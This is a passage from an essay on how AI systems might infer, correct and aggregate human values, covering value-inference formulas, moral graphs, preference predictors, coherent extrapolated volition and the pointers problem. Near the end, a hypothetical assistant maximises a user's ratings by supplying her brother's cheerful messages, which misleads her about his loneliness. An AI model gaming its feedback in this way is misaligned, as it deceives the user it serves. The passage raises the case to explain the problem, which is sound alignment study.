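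For now, Ana is the assistant's best source on that decision. After a late night, it could ask her whether she enjoyed the evening and what she thinks made it hard to stop. She may well be wrong about the cause, as the shoppers with identical stockings were, so the assistant should check her answer against a week of evenings without autoplay.

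## Using people's reasons to infer values they have not expressed

Even an assistant that understood Ana's late nights perfectly would know what she values in only a small part of her life. Suppose an AGI could make a safe pill that replaces a night's sleep. Ana has never taken or refused such a pill, and nobody has asked her about it. But the AGI deciding whether to develop the pill would need some idea of whether she would welcome it.

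*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes the value generalisation problem. People care about far more outcomes than they can ever show an attitude towards, so a machine has to predict most of their values from a small sample. For example, De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. The problem would remain even if a machine interpreted every observed choice correctly, and it gets worse as machines become more powerful. A program that picks the next song only needs to predict musical taste, whereas an AGI would need to predict how people value the new technologies and new kinds of catastrophe it could bring about.

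Statistics about other people can help predict which outcomes someone will value. Spotify, for example, can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band from what similar listeners enjoy. De Font-Reaulx thinks this approach is unreliable when an outcome depends on someone's particular circumstances, and useless when nothing like the outcome has happened before.

### From one value to another

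People often predict what others want without using statistics. De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. People value many things as means to other ends. Given some of a person's ends and her beliefs about what would further them, a machine can infer other values she has never expressed.

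De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for this. If an outcome o would affect the outcomes x₁ to xₙ, its total value to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is the value she places on o for its own sake. The impact on each x is the expected value if o happens minus the expected value if it doesn't:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)].

Here P(x|o) is the probability she gives to x if o happens, and ¬ means "not".

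His example is Miriam, who is considering a flu vaccine. Suppose she values getting flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and puts her risk at 4 per cent with the vaccine and 10 per cent without it. The impact of vaccination is (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = −4 + 10 = 6. If the discomfort of the injection is worth −2, vaccination has a total value of +4. If she is already immune, the impact is 0 and the total value is −2.

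A machine can also infer Miriam's values from her choices. If she gets the vaccine despite the discomfort, flu must be worse for her than −2/0.06, or about −33. The machine could use this to predict whether she would want a nasal spray she has never heard of. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, which would not help predict whether she wants the spray. De Font-Reaulx blames this on simple utility functions, which leave out why she values the vaccine.

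The simple formula can treat a sign of something as a cause of it. If Miriam thinks people with a handkerchief have a 50 per cent chance of having flu, and everyone else 10 per cent, the formula values a handkerchief at −50 + 10 = −40. De Font-Reaulx therefore says that a full version should be based on what would happen if someone made the outcome occur. Handing out handkerchiefs doesn't cause flu, so the impact is then 0. The outcomes on the list also must not overlap. If the −100 for flu already includes missed work, adding missed work separately would count it twice.

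### Where the chain stops

The formula uses Miriam's own probabilities, so the machine has to find out what she believes. If she had read that the vaccine raises her risk to 12 per cent, its impact would be −12 + 10 = −2, and the machine would correctly infer that she doesn't want it. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should serve what someone wants or what she would want if her beliefs were more accurate.

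The formula also cannot derive final values. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. The machine has to learn such values in some other way. Predicting the cousin's view of scorpions is easy because nearly everyone values their health. For the same reason, de Font-Reaulx is probably right that a machine could infer that people don't want an unprecedented catastrophe.

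It is harder to infer how much Ana would value the pill. If she values sleep only because it leaves her fresh for teaching, the pill would be very valuable to her. But if she also loves drifting off at the end of the day, the pill would take away that pleasure, which we couldn't infer from facts about her teaching. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex. His argument shows that people can derive many values from fewer, but the final values could still be numerous and odd. He doesn't test whether a machine using the formula would predict people's values better than existing methods.

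People sometimes act for reasons other than bringing about a later result. If Ana watches her brother's clip on Thursday because she promised to, she keeps the promise by watching it. A machine would probably have to ask people to learn about reasons like this.

### How the moral graph works

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a process for collecting such reasons from many people. It follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in treating values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because intimacy is part of what they cherish in the friendship.

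The process starts with an interview in which each participant picks one of three requests that a user might send to ChatGPT. In these requests, a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a boy who won't do his homework, and someone asks which weapons the January 6th rioters used. GPT-4 then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. Many people begin with a slogan or a rule, so GPT-4 asks what good thing it protects, when they have lived by it, or what someone they admire would focus on.

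GPT-4 then turns the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The list can distinguish between values that share a name. For one person, honesty may mean noticing how others could misinterpret her words, while for another it means admitting how weak the evidence is. If a new card seems to match an existing one, the participant sees the existing card and judges how well it represents her.

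Next, participants compare values. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. In one story, the narrator wears himself out trying to be disciplined, then discovers that curiosity about astronomy keeps him working for hours. Participants read three stories and say whether each narrator became wiser. If a majority says the narrator did, the process adds a link from the old value to the new one, such as from discipline to curiosity when motivation is a problem.

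The values and links form the "moral graph". Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, which passes support along the links. In a simplified version, each value starts with one point and adds its total to that of the next wiser value. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then B has 1 point, A has 2 and D has 3. Counting votes directly would give A and D one vote each. The ranking therefore relies on the assumption that support for A over B is also indirect support for D. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more research.

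A card would be more useful to Ana's assistant than the ranking. Suppose an interview showed that when she stays up, she is looking for signs that her brother has had a lonely day. The assistant could infer that she would also want to take his call during a film, even though her log contains only videos.

### What the trial found

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values and 100 links. About 89 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, they cite the second result as evidence that people endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, which is a much stronger claim.

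The graph contained only one small cycle, which Klingefjord and colleagues removed. This is limited evidence of consistency, because the links cover less than 3 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 values. Many pairs don't need comparing, but contradictions are less likely to appear when few pairs are compared.

They also report that the process can bring expert values to the top. In 60 conversations, the participant had had or considered an abortion. The most common value from those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the ranking as more people took part. This is a promising result, but it is a single case, and only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22 per cent) produced that value.

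In the test most relevant to inferring unexpressed values, participants judged which cards would be wise to apply in their chosen scenario. They picked 38.2 per cent of the cards written for that scenario and 38.3 per cent of those written for others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. But the process favoured cards similar to the participant's own, and a card vague enough to fit anything would also pass the test. To show that Ana's card can be used to predict her view of a new case, researchers would have to predict her view before asking her.

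The interviewer may also influence the answers. In a transcript that Klingefjord and colleagues publish, a participant begins by calling abortion murder. GPT-4, the interviewer, later asks whether consulting the Bible makes her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agrees in nearly the same words. She then objects to her card, "Religious Adherence", because she doesn't want ChatGPT to encourage Muslims or Buddhists in their faiths. GPT-4 replies that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and she accepts it for fellow Christians only. But her value went into the shared graph, so she approved the card based on a misleading description of the process.

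*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its chatbot was instructed to steer people towards changing their moral ratings without explicitly telling them to, so the result doesn't apply directly to a neutral interviewer. But a story that GPT-4 writes to make a change of values look like progress isn't neutral either, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants. Researchers could check for this by also writing the opposite story, in which someone drifts from one interest to the next until discipline helps her finish something. If readers thought both narrators had become wiser, their votes would reflect the stories more than the values.

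### Predicting one person's answers

Researchers can test predictions about a person by hiding some of her answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer ask 1,052 US adults about their life stories and their views on society, for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. An LLM then predicted each person's original answers to 150 questions. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

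The table compares the predictions with two benchmarks. The first is always choosing the sample's most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual. The second is the participants' own repeat answers, which show how consistent people are. The last column gives the share of the gap between these benchmarks that each method closed.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
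|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

An interview makes the simulations much more accurate, while demographic details barely improve on always choosing the most common answer. The often-cited figure of 85 per cent for these simulations is easy to misread. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that it is the simulations' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. On that measure, always choosing the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5, or about 75 per cent.

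The interviews did not help predict choices in economic games played for real money. The average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.21 for the participants' own repeat choices. The simulated people behaved more like rational earners than the real people did. Information that helps predict what people say may therefore help little in predicting what they do when they have something at stake.

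The simulations also overstated how closely people's attitudes matched their political ideology. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced this error by about 60 per cent. An assistant that relied on such a simulation might still treat Ana as more typical of people like her than she is. The survey also covers familiar subjects such as religion and family, so predicting those answers well is weaker evidence that a simulation can predict views on a pill that replaces sleep.

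### Patients who can no longer answer

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient can't say which treatment she wants. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical predictor that, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, would use surveys to link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that this would not respect the patient's own reasons. To address this, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning an LLM on information about the individual patient, including her own writing.

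Such a predictor would have to do at least as well as relatives, who often make these decisions now. In a typical study, patients say what they would want in imaginary emergencies, and relatives independently guess their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other surrogates. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review which found that surrogates were 68 per cent accurate and that discussing treatment beforehand did not significantly improve their accuracy. In studies covered by *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71 per cent.

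These percentages need a baseline too. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, which used imaginary strokes, surrogates were right 76.5 per cent of the time overall. They were most accurate, at 96 per cent, when the choice was between the drug tPA and no treatment. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who knew nothing about them and always guessed "yes" would have done slightly better. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only 0.18 for that choice, and lower for a choice about joining a clinical trial.

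*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have built an early prototype that is up to 70.6 per cent accurate, about as accurate as relatives are typically estimated to be. To find out how much the prototype gains from using information about the individual, one would have to compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common choice in the same cases.

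Researchers cannot fully check a prediction about a patient who has already lost the ability to decide, because even if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. This is the best test available, but *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* warns that preferences can change radically in response to illness, so a predictor that did well on healthy people might still fail for ill patients.

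Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If a patient's records contain relevant evidence of what she wanted, people can read it themselves, in context. If the records contain no such evidence, the LLM can at best base its prediction on what similar people want, while sounding as if it knew her.

The dilemma seems to leave out records that contain relevant reasons but no stated preference. A patient may never have mentioned ventilators but have written for years that she dreads being unable to recognise her family. Together with a doctor's forecast, those messages are evidence about whether she would want a ventilator, and an LLM could find them among thousands that nobody has time to read. Marchegiani's objection is still a good reason for the LLM to show relatives the original passages, so that they can judge the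 inference themselves.

### Judgements that do not add up

Some assistants fit a utility function to an LLM's estimates of what a user would pay. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether one utility function could reproduce such estimates. They gave six LLMs written descriptions of what a user wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel, then asked about the same options in two ways.

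One question is how much the user would pay, at most, for an item. Suppose the LLM answers $200 for room A, which costs $150, and $260 for room B, which costs $180. Room A then leaves the user $50 better off and room B $80, so B is better by $30. The other question is how much B's price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the rooms. A consistent LLM would answer that B could cost $30 more. If it answered that B would have to cost $10 less, its two answers would favour different rooms.

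Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, so random variation can't explain large disagreements. No model was consistent across all the tests, and five of the six failed in every combination of domain and user description. Even the best-fitting utility function missed the average answers by about 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. The answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite options in 2 to 13 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model.

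Ford and colleagues used no human data, so their study doesn't show that LLMs are less consistent than the people they stand in for. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also contradicted themselves when they chose between bets and then priced them. Ford and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves and used only one wording for each kind of question. Still, a system that treats one LLM answer as a measurement of the user's values may be measuring the effect of the question.

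Errors of this size could matter for de Font-Reaulx's formula. If the discomfort of Miriam's injection is worth −5 and flu is worth −100, vaccination is worth +1. If an LLM estimates flu at −80 instead, vaccination is worth 4.8 − 5 = −0.2, and the recommendation changes. Asking the LLM in two formats would reveal some of these errors, and a close result is a good reason to ask Miriam herself.

A machine can also show a person its reasoning before acting on it, while she can still answer. Earp and colleagues describe a similar proposal for medicine, in which a predictor drafts a person's instructions for future treatment and she corrects them while she is well. The assistant could tell Ana that it expects her to want the pill because she values sleep for the sake of her teaching. If she replies that she would miss falling asleep, the assistant has learned of a final value it could not have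 derived from her other values.

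## Correcting for error, change and disagreement

Ana says she would refuse the pill because she would miss falling asleep. She might also refuse it because she has read a false claim that it damages memory, or because a rude doctor has put her off medicine for the week. An assistant that recorded only the refusal would treat a value, a false belief and a passing mood as the same thing. An assistant has to choose between serving what she wants now and what she would want if she were calmer and better informed.

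Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates the choice with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that it holds the diamond, which is in box B. Giving Fred box A would do what he said but would hardly help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition".

Fred is easy to correct because his goal stays the same. Ana's belief about memory is also easy to correct, since the assistant can replace her estimate of the risk with an accurate one and keep everything else. Other corrections change the goal itself. Someone may drop a political cause when she realises she took it up to impress a friend, or stop wanting revenge once she has calmed down. In such cases, there is no fixed goal to check the result against.

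There is a good case for sticking to what people want now. Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend, Fred, shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky wants a different rule for very powerful machines. He thinks a genie that warned Fred that a wish would kill him, then granted it because Fred insisted, would be little better than a murderer.

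### Three ways to correct what people want

Philosophers such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed what are now called ideal-adviser theories. In Railton's version, one imagines a copy of a person, except that the copy has all the relevant information, grasps it vividly and reasons without mistakes. One then asks what the copy would want the original person to want in her actual situation. This last step is necessary because the copy's wants for herself may be useless to the original. For example, a copy who spoke every language would want the original to pack a dictionary, even though she would not need one herself.

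Loeb (1995) rejects such theories but traces their appeal to two intuitions. What is good for Ana should have some connection with what motivates her, and she should be able to be wrong about what is good for her.

Reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, uses a person's actual opinions rather than those of an imaginary copy of her. She lists her firmest judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, and notes where the two conflict. She then revises whichever she is less sure of, and repeats this until nothing conflicts. Ana might hold that an assistant should never overrule her, but also that it should stop her from driving when she is falling asleep. She could give up the judgement about driving or add an exception to the principle. The method doesn't specify how many exceptions she should accept before she looks for a simpler principle.

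Coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to everyone at once. A machine would predict what people would want if four things were true of them:

- They "knew more". Fred would ask for box B.
- They "thought faster". Ana might see after a week's thought that she could call her brother at lunchtime instead of staying up.
- They "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition.
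- They "had grown up farther together". The prediction has to include how people would argue with and influence each other, because nobody develops alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust the prediction. "Spread" is how much the outcome varies. The spread is large if the extrapolated Ana takes the pill in half of the predictions and refuses it in the rest. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when she would complain whether or not she took the pill. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to her today. She would accept a short-distance result as soon as someone explained it, but she could not understand a long-distance one.

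The machine would then look for wishes on which many people's volitions agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if one multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, 60 people with a strength of 1 would count for 60 and 10 people with a strength of 8 would count for 80. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a reason to stop anyone destroying all the cheesecakes, but not to make people eat them.

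If the predictions are too chaotic, the machine should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. The whole procedure is only a starting point, and people's extrapolated volition could replace it. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky gives less weight to his own rules about degrees of agreement. He worries that if every change requires compromise, people could hardly ever remove that requirement.

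Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates the aim so that the machine acts only where most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree. For example, nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings.

### Whether one adviser could compare every life

An ideal adviser has to know what each possible life would be like for the person living it. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers someone choosing between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Whichever she chooses, she will come to value some of what that life contains, so her comparison of the two would depend on which one she had led. The same is true of Paul's example of parenthood.

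David Sobel argued in 1994 that no adviser can get round this. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, reconstructs his argument as a series of options. An adviser who has not lived a life may lack information that only living it can supply. If she lives the candidate lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. For example, someone who has been a concert pianist cannot find out what a first piano lesson is like for a person who has never heard a piano. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she avoids this problem, but her separate verdicts may contradict each other, and she needs some way of combining them.

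Sobel also thinks that the adviser may lose the ability to judge. Murphy (1999) quotes him as saying that the limitations that full information removes help to shape people's capacity to value things at all. For example, a musician may love a piece partly because she has time to learn only a few. Murphy also reports that Rosati doubts whether the desires of such an altered person have any authority over the original person.

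Several replies accept an imperfect adviser. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs, with a points system to deal with ties and circular rankings, and argues that the result can be accurate without being perfectly precise. People choose between flavours of ice cream in a similarly imprecise way. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Gwern adds that if an adviser must never err, the argument counts against every moral theory, because anyone who applies one may make mistakes. These replies are convincing if the adviser's verdict is evidence of what is good for Ana, but less so if the verdict makes something good for her, as the original theories hold, because it is then unclear what a mistaken verdict would be wrong about.

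In a long comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, someone posting as Eliezer, presumably Yudkowsky, addresses two of Sobel's objections. One is that an adviser used to a perfect life might think an ordinary person better off dead. He attributes this to the human habit of measuring gains and losses from one's own position, with losses counting about 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains. Suppose the adviser's life is worth 100, Ana's is worth 10, and a change would raise hers to 20. Measured from 100 with losses counting double, Ana's life scores −180 now and −160 after the change, so both look terrible. Measured as outcomes, they score 10 and 20, so the change is a large improvement. An adviser that measured outcomes this way would have no reason to despise Ana's life.

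The other objection is that an adviser must live a life to judge it. The comment argues against this because someone addicted to heroin thinks heroin is a wonderful idea, and that should not count as a reason to supply it. It argues that the machine should instead model how a person would judge possible experiences by her current values. That seems right about heroin, but it lets her current values override what she would learn from a new life. Ana's current values might also have led her to reject parenthood or classical music.

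### When the order of arguments decides

The result of reflection may also depend on the order in which a person sees the evidence. Suppose Ana wants to know whether to value her sleep above keeping her brother company late at night. She will hear two arguments, and she accepts any argument that doesn't rely on a judge she has already learned to distrust.

The morning argument is that she should judge an evening by how she feels the next day, because the pleasure of the moment clouds her judgement at midnight. The midnight argument is that she should judge it while it is happening, because by the next morning she notices only how tired she is and has forgotten what the company was like.

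If Ana hears the morning argument first, she accepts it and stops trusting what she thinks at midnight. She then rejects the midnight argument as an excuse for staying up and comes to value sleep more. If she hears the midnight argument first, she stops trusting what she thinks the next morning. She then dismisses the morning argument as the grumbling of a tired person and comes to value the company more. In both cases she has heard the same two arguments, knows the same facts, applies the same rule, and can look back and approve of how she reached her conclusion.

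Giving Ana more information would not obviously help, since the two versions of her don't disagree about any fact outside her own values. Someone has to choose the order, or a rule for combining the orders. If Ana chooses now, her present preferences about how to reflect go unexamined, unlike all her other preferences. If a better-informed Ana chooses, it is unclear which version that should be, because each would choose the order that produced her. Her later approval would not settle the choice either, since she might also approve of a taste that the feed had slowly strengthened.

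There is some evidence that this happens to professional philosophers. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), presented moral dilemmas in different orders to both philosophers and other people. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. But the experiment measured quick answers to a questionnaire, and the effect might fade over years of argument.

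### Whether reflection would converge

One response is to try many orders. Yudkowsky already asks for a range of possible outcomes in his essay, and *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the goal as superposing "the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". If Ana ended up valuing company more in 95 of 100 simulated orders, the assistant would have a fairly good reason to rely on that. In the example above, each order gives a different result, so the assistant would have to leave the matter open. The comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* also recommends Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which different versions of a person settle on a common output. But someone must still decide which versions get seats and how they vote.

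Another response is that the disagreements would disappear with enough reflection. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people are unlikely to converge widely on the right values, even if the future goes well in other ways. Much of today's agreement could be shallow, because people with very different ultimate aims all want health, peace and money, which are useful for almost anything. They might disagree much more once technology let them pursue those aims directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse see more hope in bargaining between groups that still disagree.

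Betting that reflection will converge is safe only for people who have no firm values yet. If it doesn't converge, no outcome is better than another for them, so they lose nothing. But if Ana is already sure that she wants to be there for her brother, she could lose something she cares about by deferring to a process whose result depends on accidents of timing. It is more sensible for her to reflect on what she is unsure of, such as how late is too late, and to protect what she is sure of.

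Reflection can be useful without leading to a single answer. The version of Ana who prefers sleep and the version who prefers company would both object if the assistant impersonated her in messages to her brother. An assistant can rule out anything that nearly every version of her rejects, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a "no" should need less agreement than a "yes". Where the versions disagree, she may have to decide, as Chang says people do in hard choices.

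### How much people around the world agree

Yudkowsky's proposal depends on agreement between people as well as within each person. Schwartz and Anat Bardi looked for agreement between people in *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), using representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 and college students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) consistently ranked highest. Power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest, with security, conformity, achievement and hedonism in between. In 83 per cent of the samples, the average ranking correlated at 0.80 or higher with the ranking for all samples combined.

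The average rankings of two groups can agree much more closely than the rankings of two individuals. Suppose the rankings of any two people had a correlation of only 0.1. Under the formula used earlier to show why averaging makes questionnaires more stable, the average rankings of two groups of 100 people would have a correlation of 100 × 0.1/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 0.92. Nations could therefore have nearly identical average rankings even if neighbours agreed on very little.

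Ronald Fischer and Schwartz examined how values vary between individuals as well as between countries in *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011). Their three datasets covered 41,968 students and teachers from 67 countries, 42,359 people from 19 European countries, and 84,887 people from 62 countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. Values to do with autonomy, relationships and competence were important and widely shared. Only conformity appeared to be shared within countries but not between them.

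The World Values Survey also covers more specific matters, such as religion, authority, abortion and trust, where the differences are larger. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker placed 65 societies, with 75 per cent of the world's population, on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Economic development tended to move societies towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends, but a Protestant, Orthodox, Confucian or Islamic heritage still affected their values. A machine that learned "human values" from one region in one decade would therefore learn some values specific to that place and time.

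In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues studied conflicts between values. People in 233 countries and territories used a website to make almost 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. On average they strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included many Asian countries, and stronger in one made up largely of Latin American countries and countries with French influence.

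The visitors chose to take part, and young, educated men were heavily overrepresented, so the averages don't describe national populations. The forced choices also can't measure how much anyone minded the result. But the experiment shows how people can agree that every life matters and still give different answers when the car can't spare everyone.

### What different disagreements do to "human values"

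Suppose Ana's school is deciding whether to offer the sleep-replacing pill to its staff. One colleague thinks it damages the heart and another thinks it is safe, but both want the staff to be healthy. Their dispute is about facts, so better evidence could end it, and it doesn't count against speaking of "human values" as a single set. A survey that asked only whether people approved of the pill might still record the dispute as a difference in values.

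Two other colleagues accept the same medical evidence and care about both health and freedom of choice. One would ban the pill because of a small risk, and the other would let people decide. They disagree about priorities, and more evidence about the heart may not change that. "Human values" could still name a list they share, but a machine couldn't work out from that list what to do at the school. Most of the broad agreement that Schwartz and Bardi found is compatible with disputes like this, because two people can both rank benevolence above power and still weigh health against freedom differently.

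Finally, one teacher thinks sleep is part of a natural human life and worth keeping for its own sake, while another sees it as lost time. If they still disagree after sharing all their evidence and experience, they have different final values. In that case, no single set of human values includes a verdict on sleep. "Human values" could then refer either to the values the two share or to a collection of values that conflict.

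*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that the phrase "human values" fails however one reads it. If it means particular preferences that everybody shares, there are effectively none. If it means ideals that everybody could accept, such as justice or welfare, they are too abstract to guide a machine. The first claim is true if every single person must share the preference. Even if each person independently had a 99 per cent chance of sharing it, the chance that 1,000 people all did would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. But a preference that 99 per cent of people share is still a substantial fact about humans, and Arbital's version of extrapolated volition requires agreement only among most people.

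The same paper, from 2026, argues that a system can be called aligned only with particular principals, the people whose goals it is supposed to serve. The program that chooses Ana's videos may be well aligned with the company that runs it and badly aligned with her. The paper predicts that alignment will become more difficult as systems become more general and affect more people, because their principals will disagree more. It also argues that even if people agreed on a fair procedure instead of on values, the procedure could still produce a badly specified goal, and people might be unable to check what the system does.

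This argument doesn't make the choice of principals arbitrary. Yudkowsky's proposal also has principals, all the people now alive, and he holds that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Someone could object that this leaves out animals and future generations except where living people care about them, but it at least makes clear who counts, which the phrase "human values" does not. The staff at Ana's school could agree that the pill should be safe and optional, and leave each teacher's assistant to find out whether that teacher would miss falling asleep.

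## Stating a value in concepts the machine shares

Suppose Ana's assistant has worked out that she stays up because she doesn't want her brother to be lonely. It still has to connect that value to something in its own model of the world. Ana can't see loneliness directly, so she infers it from how often her brother writes and how he sounds. The assistant may have no matching concept, or one that covers slightly different cases.

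### The pointers problem

A latent variable is a quantity in a statistical model that is inferred from data, not observed directly. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables. People care about trees, cars and each other's happiness, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. They also care about the real state of these things, not only their own estimate of it. Ana wants her brother to be happy, and she would not be satisfied if someone convinced her that he was when he wasn't. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in a machine's model.

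A machine that learns from people's ratings gets only their estimates of how good something is. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. People rank such a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise they don't notice the genocide. The AI may conclude that people prefer killings that stay out of the news.

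The same thing could happen with Ana. Suppose her brother is lonely on half his evenings. He sends a cheerful message on 90 per cent of the evenings when he isn't lonely and 30 per cent of those when he is. Cheerful messages then arrive on 60 per cent of evenings (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). When one arrives, there is a 75 per cent chance that he isn't lonely (0.45/0.6), so Ana has good reason to rate those evenings higher. Her assistant can remind his friends to invite him out, which cuts his lonely evenings to 20 per cent, or it can offer him cheerful wording for every message.

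| What the assistant does | Evenings with a cheerful message | Evenings when he isn't lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% |
| Reminds his friends | 78% | 80% |
| Supplies cheerful wording | 100% | 50% |

An assistant that maximises Ana's ratings supplies the wording of the messages. If Ana doesn't know this, she will still take each message to mean there is a 75 per cent chance that he isn't lonely, although the chance is now only 50 per cent.

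The assistant could ask Ana to rank its actions instead of the results, but this works only if she can predict what the actions would do. Some actions may not fit her model of the world, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's. Watching her choices doesn't solve the problem either, because she may care about strangers she will never affect, and her choices can't show how much she cares about them.

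Some latent variables correspond to nothing. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. A machine that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but a more accurate model contains no ghosts for the value to refer to. A commenter on the post argues that no general rule for matching concepts should decide such cases. People already know what it is like to stop believing in something they valued, the commenter says, and the machine should learn how they would want to deal with it. For example, a man who tended his grandmother's grave to please her ghost might stop when he no longer believes in ghosts, or he might continue out of respect. The commenter seems right, since the machine could not learn which he would prefer from a better theory of ghosts.

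### When the machine's model changes

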